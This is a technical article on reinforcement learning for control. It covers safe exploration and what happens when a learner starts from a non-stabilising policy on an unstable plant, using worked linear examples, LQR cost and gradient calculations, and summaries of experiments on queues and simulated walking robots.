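# Unstable initial policies and safe exploration in reinforcement learning for control

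## Feedback, stability and data gathered by the policy being trained

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, measures the result and adjusts the rule it uses to choose actions. In control, that rule is a controller that reads sensors and sets the motors, valves or control surfaces of a machine or industrial process many times a second. While learning, the program has to try inputs whose effects it cannot yet predict, and on a real machine some of those effects are unacceptable, such as a collision, a stall or a burst vessel. Safe exploration is the part of the subject that deals with this risk.

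Balancing a stick upright on the palm is the standard small example of an unstable system. The stick falls unless the hand keeps moving under it, and a short stick falls faster than a long one. Stein's lecture *Respect the Unstable* (2003) gives the growth rate of the error as √(g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the length of the stick. Nearly the same equation describes the pitch (nose up or down) of an aircraft whose lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was deliberately built this way. In some flight conditions its pitch error grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. Stein likens flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which no pilot could do for long. The flight computers adjusted the control surfaces with up to 40 commands a second (NASA, 2021).

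Engineers worked out the X-29 aircraft's control laws before it flew. A controller that had to learn them in flight could crash before it found good ones. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes safe exploration from the wider field of safe reinforcement learning by requiring every intermediate policy, as well as the final one, to respect the constraints. In the paper's setting, the learner also cannot stop just short of an unsafe state, because an interaction, once begun, runs until the task is over. An accurate simulator largely removes the problem, since the learner can fail in simulation without causing damage.

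### The closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state x is the list of variables that describe it at a moment (for pitch, the angle and the rate of rotation), and the input u is whatever the controller can set. A policy is the rule that chooses the input from the state. Reinforcement learning has its own words for the same things, "environment" for the plant and "action" for the input; Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set the two vocabularies side by side. Most exact results concern a linear plant that the controller reads at regular intervals:

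x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B describes the effect of the input, and w(t) is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The usual policy is linear as well, u(t) = Kx(t), and the matrix K is its gain. Putting the policy into the plant equation gives

x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t) + w(t)

Plant and policy together form the closed loop, with A + BK as its dynamics matrix. Applying the equation t times in a row gives

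x(t) = (A + BK)ᵗ x(0) + Σᵢ (A + BK)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ w(i), with i running from 0 to t − 1.

Powers of A + BK multiply both the initial error and every later disturbance. If the state lies along an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix only scales, the closed loop multiplies it by λᵗ over t steps, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The spectral radius ρ(A + BK) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, so it sets the long-run rate of growth or decay. When it is below 1, the effects of the initial error and past disturbances decay geometrically, and bounded disturbances leave the state bounded. When it is above 1, errors in at least one direction grow exponentially. When it is exactly 1, errors persist, and the effect of a steady disturbance can accumulate without bound.

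A policy K is stabilising if ρ(A + BK) < 1, and a plant is open-loop stable if the zero policy, K = 0, is stabilising. *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz, 2021) uses a more quantitative definition, which requires ‖x(t)‖ ≤ m·exp(−αt)·‖x(0)‖ for some positive constants m and α. The constant α is the rate of decay, and m limits how large the state can grow before it decays. The spectral radius gives little information about m, which matters a good deal for safety.

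A one-variable plant illustrates the condition. Without control, an error that grows at a rate of 6 per second and is sampled 40 times a second is multiplied by about 1.16 at each step. With the input scaled so that B = 1, the plant is x(t+1) = 1.16x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the closed loop multiplies the state by 1.16 + K. The stabilising gains are therefore those between −2.16 and −0.16. A gain of −0.1 is too weak to stop the growth, and a gain of −2.5 makes the state overshoot zero and land further away on the other side. With K = −0.5 the factor is 0.66, so a state that starts at zero stays within about 2.9 of zero as long as no disturbance is larger than 1.

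Real plants are nonlinear and their actuators have limits. A linear approximation is usually adequate near the operating point, but a policy that works there may fail further out. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a given policy brings the plant back. Stein stresses that an unstable plant with bounded inputs can only be stable locally. In the one-variable example, suppose the input must stay between -1 and 1. At x = 6.25 the strongest input only just cancels the growth, and beyond that point no policy can bring the state back. Stein's real-world example is a prototype of the Saab Gripen, also an unstable aircraft, which crashed on landing in 1989. Press reports at the time attributed the crash to control laws that became unstable once the control surfaces reached their maximum speed.

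### What a policy costs

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the problem of choosing inputs to minimise

J = Σₜ [x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t)]

summed over all future steps. Q and R are positive definite matrices with which the designer weighs errors in the state against control effort. The best policy turns out to be linear, so the search can run over gains K alone. For a stabilising gain and no disturbance, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the cost from a starting state x(0) as x(0)ᵀPx(0), where P is the unique positive definite solution of the discrete Lyapunov equation. In the notation used here that equation is

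(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P = −(Q + KᵀRK)

Multiplying both sides by the state shows why. At each step, xᵀPx falls by exactly the cost of that step. The total cost is therefore the initial value of xᵀPx minus its final value, which is zero if the state decays to zero. This means xᵀPx is also a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, and whose steady decrease proves stability. There is no general method for constructing a Lyapunov function for nonlinear plants, and Vernade and colleagues describe the search as hard work that takes skill and experience.

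If the closed loop is unstable, the state does not die out and the sum is infinite. In the one-variable example with Q = R = 1, the equation gives P = (1 + K²)/(1 − (1.16 + K)²). P is 2.2 at K = −0.5, 13 at −0.2 and 52 at −0.17, and it grows without bound as K approaches −0.16. At K = −0.1 the formula gives −8.2, which cannot be a cost. The equation still has a solution there, but the infinite sum diverges, so P does not measure the policy's performance.

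Disturbances that never stop make the plain sum of costs infinite even for a good policy, so researchers often use the average cost per step instead, or multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ with a discount factor γ below 1. However, a finite discounted cost is not evidence that a policy is stable. *On the Analysis of Model-free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) gives the exact condition for a finite discounted cost, ρ(A + BK) < 1/√γ, which is looser than the stability condition ρ(A + BK) < 1. With γ = 0.7 the bound is about 1.195, so in the example even the policy of doing nothing has a finite cost while the state grows without limit.

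### Data from the current policy

Most reinforcement learning algorithms collect data with the current policy, as Vernade and colleagues note. Data gathered while the policy being trained controls the plant are called on-policy data. In *Stability-Certified On-Policy Data-Driven LQR via Recursive Learning and Policy Gradient*, Sforni, Carnevale and colleagues (2026) describe a method that collects such data and updates the policy at every time step. The controller applies u(t) = K(t)x(t) + d(t), where d(t) is a small added signal called a dither, and records the next state. A least-squares fit that gives older samples less weight then refines the estimates of the matrices A and B. One gradient step on the LQR cost, computed with these estimates instead of the true matrices, turns K(t) into K(t+1), the gain used at the next time step.

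Without the dither, and with a fixed gain K, the input is always exactly Kx, and every sample satisfies x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t), apart from the disturbance. Many pairs of A and B fit such data equally well, so the learner cannot tell how the system would behave under another gain.

In this loop the learner applies every intermediate gain to the plant. Because the gain keeps changing, the state after t steps depends on a product of different matrices, so checking each matrix separately is not enough to establish stability. Take the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and its mirror image with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Each has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet the state of a closed loop that alternates between them can grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. For such switched systems, *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) uses a joint spectral radius, which is a property of the whole set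 of matrices. Sforni and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping the update step small, so that the gain changes slowly compared with the plant. They prove that every gain is stabilising, provided the first gain and the first estimates are close to the right ones.

Off-policy data come from an input other than the policy being trained, such as a test signal, a human operator or an older controller. Machine-learning researchers use the term slightly differently. They class Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm that trains neural-network policies, as off-policy because it learns from random samples of stored measurements, including many that earlier policies produced. But its current policy still drives the machine. When Vernade and colleagues trained it on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the first 100 steps used random actions and the robot needed about 200,000 samples before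 it ran well. They warn that algorithms of this type can violate stability and safety requirements during learning, even when the designer has written those requirements into the cost function. The machine's behaviour depends on the policy acting on it, whichever data the update uses. Collecting data with a separate input can also be unsafe, because a random test signal without feedback lets the state of an unstable plant grow.

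### Episodes and single runs

Most reinforcement learning algorithms also assume that training is divided into episodes. The learner acts for a fixed time or until some condition ends the attempt, and then a reset returns the plant to a starting state. *NeoRL* (2024) points out that resetting is easy in simulation but often prohibitive on a real machine, where somebody usually has to do it by hand. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly criticizes common benchmarks for supplying a reset mechanism that the real world lacks. The alternative is to learn from a single trajectory without resets.

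A reset limits the damage that a bad policy can do. In the one-variable example, doing nothing for half a second multiplies the error by about 20, and doing nothing for a full second multiplies it by about 400. After a reset, the next policy starts afresh, but in a single run it starts from wherever the last policy left the state, which may already be outside the new policy's region of attraction. Results for the two settings are therefore hard to compare directly. The method of Perdomo and colleagues draws many independent trajectories from a simulator. Sforni and colleagues use a single trajectory, and they say the main drawback of many rival methods is that each iteration requires restarting the real plant. Yang and colleagues use an intermediate setting, in which the learner may start from any state but may not end a run early.

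### Stability and safety

Stability concerns where the state ends up and whether it stays bounded, while safety concerns where it goes at any time. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) uses terms from computer science to describe safety as the requirement that bad things never happen, and asymptotic stability as an example of "liveness", the requirement that a good thing eventually happens.

The safe set is the set of states the plant is allowed to be in. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define it by a list of constraints, gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i, such as a maximum angle or a minimum distance. Usage varies between papers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls the permitted states the constraint set and keeps "safe set" for a forward invariant subset, meaning that any trajectory starting in the subset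 stays there.

A state in the safe set can still lead to a constraint violation later. In the one-variable example with inputs limited to 1, suppose the safe set contains the states between −10 and 10. A state of 7 is in this set, but beyond 6.25 the input is too weak to bring the state back. Even with the strongest correction, the state crosses the limit eleven steps later, in a little over a quarter of a second. Hao and colleagues therefore define a second set, the feasible set of a policy, which contains the states from which that policy keeps the plant within the constraints forever.

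A stabilising policy can still be unsafe. For example, a closed loop whose matrix has rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.8) is stable, because its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8. If it starts at (0, 1), the second variable feeds the first as it decays, and the first equals 20(0.9ᵗ − 0.8ᵗ) after t steps. The first variable is 2 after one step and 3.4 after two, peaks at about 5.4 after six, and falls below 1 only at the 29th. If the safe set limits it to 3, this policy breaks the limit at the second step. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) works through the general two-variable case. Such growth requires a non-normal matrix, roughly one whose eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other, and *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* notes that the temporary growth can be arbitrarily large while the spectral radius stays below 1. The constant m in the definition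 of exponential stability bounds this growth, and it can differ enormously between controllers with the same decay rate.

A policy can also keep a plant safe without stabilising it. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 22 can keep a room within acceptable limits indefinitely, although the temperature never settles. A policy that leaves the plant alone until it nears a limit and then pushes it back works in the same way.

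Stabilizing an operating point does not guarantee safety, because the task defines the safe set and trajectories returning to the operating point may leave that set on the way. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) remarks that an asymptotically stable set is necessarily forward invariant, which can seem to imply that stability guarantees safety. However, this invariance applies to the stable set itself, which may be only the operating point.

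The stability of a learning controller can change as it learns. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) proves that, with high probability, the system is stable after a period of exploration. The learner may still apply unstable control laws during learning, so the paper recommends a backup policy that takes over whenever the state leaves a predefined region. This policy can be designed by other means or from earlier test data.

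## How a non-stabilising first policy makes data collection diverge

If a learner's first policy is not stabilising, the state grows while the learner is still collecting the data for its first correction. The growth also spoils the correction, because large states produce large, noisy updates. A plant with one variable shows both effects:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

With u = Kx, the closed loop multiplies the state by 1.2 + K at every step, so the stabilising gains lie between −2.2 and −0.2. Suppose the state starts at 0.1 and a safety switch stops the plant when the state passes 10. With K = 0, the state after t steps is 0.1 × 1.2ᵗ, which passes the limit at step 26 because ln 100 / ln 1.2 is about 25.3. A gain of +0.3 raises the factor to 1.5, and the shutdown comes at step 12. With K = −0.5, the factor is 0.7 and the state shrinks from the start. A learner that does not know the sign of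 B cannot tell whether +0.3 or −0.3 is the better first gain.

### One update from a bad gain

Policy-gradient methods estimate how the cost J changes with the policy's parameters, then move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. With a single gain K, the update replaces K with K − η·dJ/dK, where η is a small step size chosen by the designer.

Suppose the cost per step is x² + u² and the state starts at 1. Over an infinite horizon, every non-stabilising gain has infinite cost, so there is no gradient to follow. *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) makes the same point about a harder version of LQR, in which the controller has only noisy and incomplete measurements. From a non-stabilising start, no step size guarantees that the next policy will be stabilising. Most of the theory therefore assumes a stabilising first policy. *Learning Stabilizing Policies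 via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) calls this assumption a major obstacle, since it rules out using policy gradients to find such a policy.

In practice a learner works with trial runs of limited length, or rollouts, whose cost is always finite. Write a for 1.2 + K. The state at step t is aᵗ and the input is Kaᵗ, so the cost of T steps and its derivative are

J(K) = (1 + K²) Σₜ a²ᵗ

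dJ/dK = 2K Σₜ a²ᵗ + (1 + K²) Σₜ 2t·a²ᵗ⁻¹

with t running from 0 to T − 1. At K = 0 the first term of the derivative vanishes and the second is the sum of 2t × 1.2²ᵗ⁻¹. For a 26-step rollout this comes to about 1.13 million, and the last five steps supply 87% of it. A ten-step rollout with the same gain gives only about 990.

Even a step size of 0.00001, multiplied by 1.13 million, moves the gain from 0 to about −11.3. The direction is right, but the new gain is far past the other edge of the stabilising range. The closed loop now multiplies the state by about −10 at each step, so a state of 0.1 passes the limit of 10 in two steps. A second such update would move the gain to about +10⁴⁸.

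At K = −0.5 the sums converge, and the infinite-horizon cost is J = (1 + K²)/(1 − a²). Its derivative is

2K/(1 − a²) + 2a(1 + K²)/(1 − a²)²

With a = 0.7 the two terms are −1.96 and 6.73, so the gradient is about 4.8. The same step size now changes the gain by 0.00005.

| First gain | Factor per step | Steps from 0.1 to beyond 10 | Gradient over 26 steps from x = 1 | Gain after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
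| +0.3 | 1.5 | 12 | 41 billion | about −410,000 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 26 | 1.13 million | −11.3 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 49 | 25,000 | −0.35 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | never | 4.8 | −0.50005 |

A non-stabilising first gain can still lead to a stabilising one. In the third row, the update moves the gain from −0.1 to −0.35, which is inside the stabilising range. Whether this happens depends on the step size, the length of the rollout and the plant's growth rate, which the learner does not know. From K = 0, only step sizes between roughly 0.0000002 and 0.000002 would have worked. A step size of 0.000001 is in that range, but it would take more than 60,000 updates to move the gain from −0.5, which is already stabilising, to the best value of about −0.79.

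Programmers usually clip oversized updates. In an experiment on a two-variable LQR problem, *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025) limits the gradient to ±0.01 and each entry of the gain to the range from −1 to 1. This prevents a jump to −11 but still allows destabilising gains. In this problem, the closed loop is unstable whenever the first entry of the gain has the wrong sign, as it does in half of the permitted range.

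Clipping also slows the correction. If each update can change the gain by at most 0.01, the learner in the one-variable example must complete 21 rollouts, with gains from 0 to −0.20, before it reaches a stabilising gain. This may be tolerable if the system is reset after each rollout, but in a single run with 26 steps between updates, the state would grow by a factor of about 10²² in that time.

A mediocre first gain gives a much lower total cost than a non-stabilising one. In the example, the total cost is 1.95 with the best gain and 2.45 with K = −0.5. With K = 0, it has reached about 29,800 after 26 steps and is still growing by 44% per step. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) describes this as a general pattern, in which the extra cost is exponential without a stabilising controller and linear with a stabilising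 but suboptimal one.

### Noise in the gradient estimates

These calculations use the exact gradient. A learner that does not know the plant has to estimate the gradient from rollouts, and the estimates become noisier as the state grows. REINFORCE, one of the simplest estimators, adds random noise to the inputs, records the total cost of each rollout and shifts the policy towards the inputs that preceded low costs. If the closed loop is unstable, the total cost depends heavily on small random differences early in the rollout. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) computes the variance of the gradient estimate exactly for four linear systems. As the rollout gets longer, the variance stays bounded if the spectral radius of the closed loop is below 1, grows roughly polynomially if it is 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

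*Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient estimates are pure noise. The learner adjusts a list of inputs, all initially zero, to a one-variable plant whose starting state is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The average gradient is zero by symmetry, but a single rollout gives an estimate proportional to its starting state, and the constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the length of the rollout. With a growth factor of 1.2, a cost of ½x² per step and 26 steps, the estimate for the first input is about 24,800 times the starting state. Its standard deviation is about 14,300, so the learner would have to average about 200 million rollouts to reduce the standard error to 1.

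The same thing happens on nonlinear plants. *PIPPS* (2019) varies the policy parameters for a cart-pole, a cart that has to balance a pole, along a straight line. At one point, the variance of a gradient obtained by differentiating through simulated trajectories is about 400,000 times larger than at the start, and an accurate estimate would need about 400 million trajectories. The true cost changes smoothly along the whole line, so the problem lies in the estimator, and the paper finds that resampling the simulated trajectories avoids the explosion in variance. A better estimator can therefore fix the gradient, but it does not stop the state of a real machine from diverging during the rollout.

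Policy gradient methods run into trouble before the gain leaves the stabilising range. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) derives a lower bound on the noise in gradient estimates that tends to infinity as the closed loop approaches the edge of stability. For an unstable one-variable plant, the bound also tends to infinity as the effect of the input on the state shrinks to zero. The exact gradient also grows without limit near the edge of stability. At K = −0.201, just inside the range, the infinite-horizon gradient is about 520,000, and a step size of 0.00001 would move the gain to −5.4, so even a stabilising first gain can lead to an unstable second one.

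### What a diverging run records

Some learners fit a model of the plant to the data and design the controller from that model. They need data on every direction of the state space, but data from an unstable plant mostly cover one. If the example had a second variable that shrank by a factor of 0.9 per step, and both variables started at 1, then after 26 steps without control the first would be 114 and the second 0.065. If each sensor reads a mixture of the two, a 0.1% error in the reading is larger than the second variable's whole contribution. Such data are ill-conditioned, meaning that small measurement errors cause large errors in the fitted model.

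Two variables that grow at the same rate cause a worse error. Suppose both grow by a factor of 1.2 per step without control and each has its own small disturbances. The early disturbances determine the direction in which the state grows. The deviation at right angles to that direction stays about as small as the disturbances because later disturbances cancel its growth. In a least-squares fit, this cancellation looks like decay, so the fitted factor converges to 1/1.2, or about 0.83, instead of 1.2. The learner then treats an unstable direction as stable, and a longer run does not correct the mistake. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* uses the term "regular" for plants that have no repeated unstable directions of this kind.

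Actuator limits also distort the data, in addition to creating the danger that the state passes a point from which no permitted input can bring it back. Suppose the input has to stay between −1 and 1. At x = 6, every gain below about −0.17 produces the same input, −1, so the data from that step don't show which of these gains is better. The distortion is worse if the learner records the commanded input instead of the one the plant received. With K = −0.5, the commanded input is −3, but the plant receives −1 and the next state is 6.2. A learner that already has the right value of A would then estimate B as 0.33, a third of its true value. In that model, a gain of −3.6 brings the state to zero in one step, but on the real plant it is unstable because the factor is 1.2 − 3.6 = −2.4.

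A growing state also leaves the region where a linear model is accurate. For a pendulum, the linear model replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. This overstates the effect of gravity by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by 21% at 60 degrees, so measurements from a large swing give the wrong growth rate for the upright position. In other plants, the state stays bounded. *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference* (Werner and Peherstorfer, 2025) simulates a chemical reactor that goes into a steady oscillation after any disturbance. The same states then recur, and further samples add little information.

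The safety switch makes the problem worse because it ends attempts with the worst gains soonest, leaving the least data from them. In the example, an attempt with K = 0 ends after 26 steps, one with K = +0.3 after 12, and one with the "corrected" gain of −11.3 after 2.

Werner and Peherstorfer measured how much of this difficulty comes from the way the data are collected. On five simulated plants, each with thousands of state variables, they compared random test inputs with a method that stabilises the plant while sampling it. Their method fits a controller to the few directions of the state space that the data cover so far, uses that controller to generate the next sample, and then adds a direction. They counted how many queries to the simulated plant each approach needed to produce a stabilising controller.

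| Simulated plant | Stabilising while sampling | Random inputs, one trajectory | Random inputs, several trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating machine tool | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| Brazilian power network under heavy load | 20 | none within 300 | none within 300 |
| Chemical reactor | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Crystal clusters | 16 | 70 | 30 |
| Flow behind an obstacle | 10 | 250 | 120 |

The gain is small for the reactor, whose state stays bounded anyway, and very large for the power network and the flow. These figures do not carry over directly to a running machine. When the data become ill-conditioned, all the methods compared are allowed to put the plant into a chosen state and query it again, which is easy only in simulation. The first few inputs are also random in every case, because no controller exists yet.

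### Training neural networks from a random start

A neural-network policy usually starts with random parameters, so it is not guaranteed to stabilise the plant. In *System stabilization with policy optimization on unstable latent manifolds*, Werner and Peherstorfer (2024) trained networks on three unstable simulated plants with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They observed that the intermediate policies often destabilise the plant further, and that the learner can run the plant only briefly before the data become meaningless. When instability cut an episode short, they added an estimate of the cost of the missing steps. They tried 1,728 combinations of settings for each plant and method. Many never produced a stabilising policy, particularly when DDPG used the plant's full state.

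In *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) tested how much the first policy matters. Their program trains two networks together, a policy and a certificate of its stability, on a two-variable plant with random disturbances. The certificate is a counterpart of a Lyapunov function for random systems, and its expected value must fall at every step until the state reaches a target region. A verifier checks this condition on a grid of states, with a margin that covers the states in between, and adds every violation to the training data.

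Before this joint training, they pre-trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, giving a reward of 1 whenever the state was in the target region. Without pre-training, the program certified no policy. It certified a policy in 1 of 10 runs after 20 PPO iterations, in 7 after 30, and in all 10 after 40 or 50. Each iteration used 30 episodes, so 40 iterations took 1,200 episodes.

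They also ran the program with the pre-trained policy frozen, so that only the certificate could change. It then certified 0, 6, 9 and 10 runs out of 10 after the same numbers of iterations. Across 40 runs, joint training certified only three policies that the frozen version could not, so nearly all of the stabilising happened during pre-training. In a failed run they examined, the certificate satisfied the condition everywhere except at one point in a corner. Fixing that point would have required both networks to change their outputs across the whole state space, which small gradient steps are unlikely to achieve.

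No state diverged in this experiment, because the state space is bounded and the program samples the dynamics wherever it needs to. A bad first policy can therefore make the optimisation fail even when the data stay bounded. The pre-training also had to start from a random policy, which was harmless in simulation.

### Queues that grow without limit

In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024) studied plants whose state can grow without bound and is never reset. In the simplest, one server chooses at each step which of two queues to serve. A job arrives in the first queue with probability 0.2 and in the second with probability 0.1. An attempt to serve a queue succeeds with probability 0.3 for the first and 0.8 for the second. To keep up, the server has to spend at least two thirds of its time on the first queue and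 an eighth on the second, so the task is feasible and leaves about a fifth of the server's time free.

The untrained policy chooses at random, so each queue gets half of the time. It completes 0.15 jobs per step in the first queue while 0.2 arrive, so that queue grows by one job every 20 steps on average. This first policy is therefore not stabilising, and ordinary PPO did not fix it in the experiments. About 40% of PPO's choices went to an empty queue, and it was unstable in all six main test settings, which included harder versions of this plant and a network with two servers.

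Pavse and colleagues give two reasons. First, chance obscures the effect of each decision, because a new job may arrive just as the server completes one, and serving an empty queue may appear to do no harm. Second, as the queues lengthen, the network has to choose actions in states far outside its training data, such as 10,000 waiting jobs when it has trained on queues of ten.

Their remedy, STOP, addresses both problems. It adds the change in a Lyapunov function, such as the sum of the squared queue lengths, to the cost of each step. One more job then adds 2,001 to the cost if the queue holds 1,000 jobs, but only 3 if it holds one. STOP also feeds the network a logarithm of the queue lengths, which turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2. With only the added cost term, the learner on the simplest plant soon stopped serving empty queues, and after 100,000 steps there was a 95% chance of finding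 at most 20 jobs waiting. On a harder version, the learner needed both changes to perform well, and the logarithm alone did not stabilise the queues.

The baseline was MaxWeight, a scheduling rule from queueing theory that requires knowing the service rates. STOP matched or beat it in four of the six settings, and in one of the other two the load was so high that every method was unstable.

STOP started from the same random policy as PPO and had no resets, so it is a clear case of a learner recovering from a non-stabilising start. However, at most one job arrives in each queue per step, so the queues grow only linearly and the learner has time to improve. Pavse and colleagues updated the policy every 200 steps. With the same interval and K = 0, the state of the plant in the 1.2 example would grow by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁵ before the first update.

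In a preliminary test with five trials, PPO also had a backup policy, MaxWeight, which took over when the longest queue exceeded 100 jobs and ran until the longest queue was below 50. PPO needs on-policy data, so it learned only from the short periods when it was in control. Its policy stayed poor, the longest queue soon passed 100 again, and in the long run PPO did much worse than STOP.

### Counting falls

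In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) counted how often simulated walking robots fell during training, averaged over ten runs. The robots were the running robot HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot. Plain PPO had no protection, while the other methods used a pretrained recovery controller that took over when the robot leaned or sank too far. Two of these methods followed published ones that keep the recovery steps in the training data but replace the recovery controller's actions with those the policy had proposed. One of the two also subtracted a penalty from the reward. SafeExplorer, their own method, leaves the recovery steps out of the gradient and imitates the recovery controller only where the recovery succeeded.

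| Robot | Training steps | Plain PPO | Recovery, relabelled actions | Recovery, relabelled actions and penalty | SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 million | 3,899 | 1,298 | 1,135 | 15 |
| Ant | 8 million | 37,600 | 51,987 | 55,202 | 866 |
| Go1 | 16 million | 17,458 | 1,753 | 5,410 | 830 |

With plain PPO, the Ant fell about once every 210 steps throughout training and never learned to walk well. HalfCheetah learned despite thousands of falls. The counts cover whole training runs, so they do not show how many falls came early, and they exclude any falls while training the recovery controllers.

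On the Ant, the two published methods fell more often than PPO without a recovery controller. The controller was unreliable there, completing only 70% to 91% of its recoveries. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the robot keeps returning to unsafe states, the recovery keeps failing, and the policy never learns to avoid those states by itself. Imitating only the successful recoveries broke the cycle. SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions without this feature reached it in at most two.

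Learning from scratch on a physical robot can also succeed. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot that learned to walk in about an hour, entirely on the hardware, with each of two different algorithms. They designed it to withstand the wear of exploration and to be easy to repair, but warn that a cheaper version of the motors wears out and overheats more easily. Because a low four-legged robot stays standing when its motors hold still, a bad first policy wastes time and wears out parts but does not make the robot's state grow exponentially.

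## What changes when the plant is stable without control

If a plant is open-loop stable, the learner already has a stabilising first policy, which is to leave the input at zero. That policy is also a fallback, because the state decays once the input is switched off. Take the plant

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

Without control, each step removes a tenth of the error, so an error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 steps. An input adds its full value to the next state, 0.9 of its value to the one after, then 0.81, and so on. If no input is larger than U, all the inputs together add at most

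U(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10U

When the plant is stable without control, any sequence of bounded inputs produces bounded outputs, however badly the inputs are chosen. Engineers call this property bounded-input bounded-output stability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture S11 Muddiest Points* explains it informally as nice inputs producing nice outputs, where "nice" means bounded.

Random disturbances also do limited harm. If noise with variance 1 enters at every step, the variance v of the state follows v(t+1) = 0.81v(t) + 1 and settles at about 5.3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.3. On the 1.2 plant from the previous section, the same noise produces a standard deviation of about 13,700 after 50 steps.

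The factor of 10 depends on how fast the state decays. If the state shrank by only 1% per step, the bound would be 100U. Stability alone therefore doesn't determine how large test inputs can safely be, and a learner with no other information about the plant has to start with small ones.

Stein's example is the Airbus A320, which has no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the main control surfaces but has a stable airframe. If the electronic controls fail in cruise, the aircraft can keep flying, and the crew can bring it down with a mechanical trim system. After the same failure in an unstable aircraft such as the X-29, the pilot has to eject. Stein warns that even in the A320, losing the controls just before an automatic touchdown could be catastrophic.

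Stein also uses a theorem by Hendrik Bode to explain why an unstable plant leaves less room for error. The sensitivity of a control loop is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency. Without feedback, it is 1 at every frequency. For a stable plant with a stable controller, the logarithm of the sensitivity integrates to zero over all frequencies, so suppressing disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them by an equal amount at others. For an unstable plant, the integral is at least π times the sum of the unstable growth rates, so amplification outweighs suppression. The X-29's error grew at 6 per second, and its hardware responded predictably only up to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculates that even the best controller meeting the requirements would amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.75. With no unstable growth, the same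 calculation gives about 1.08.

### Feedback can destabilise a stable plant

With u = Kx, the closed loop multiplies the state of the 0.9 plant by 0.9 + K at every step, so the stabilising gains lie between −1.9 and 0.1. At K = −2 the factor is −1.1, so the state changes sign and grows by 10% in magnitude at every step. A state that starts at 0.1 passes 10 in magnitude at step 49. At K = 0.2 the factor is 1.1, and the state grows at the same rate without changing sign.

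A neural-network policy that reads the state is feedback too, and near the operating point it acts roughly like a gain. A gain K drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would stabilise the 0.9 plant 51% of the time and the 1.2 plant 41% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures would be 98% and about 0.003%. Starting a network with outputs close to zero is therefore a good precaution on a stable plant, but on an unstable one it almost guarantees that the first policy will fail to stabilise it.

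In *MAD*, Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) consider nonlinear plants that are already stable, meaning that inputs and disturbances of finite total size produce states of finite total size. They point out that a randomly initialised policy acting on the current state can still make the closed loop unstable. They propose a class of policies that cannot destabilise such a plant.

An input signal planned in advance, without reference to the state, does not have this problem because it adds to the state without changing the matrix A. On a stable linear plant, the 10U bound is therefore the only concern.

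Actuator limits give some protection against bad feedback. If the input must stay between −1 and 1, the bound of 10 applies to every policy, including a neural network. With K = −2, the 0.9 plant ends up oscillating between about −0.53 and 0.53. With K = 0.2, the state approaches 10 from any positive starting point. Neither gain is stabilising, because the state does not return to zero, but the state stays bounded in both cases.

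### Temporary growth

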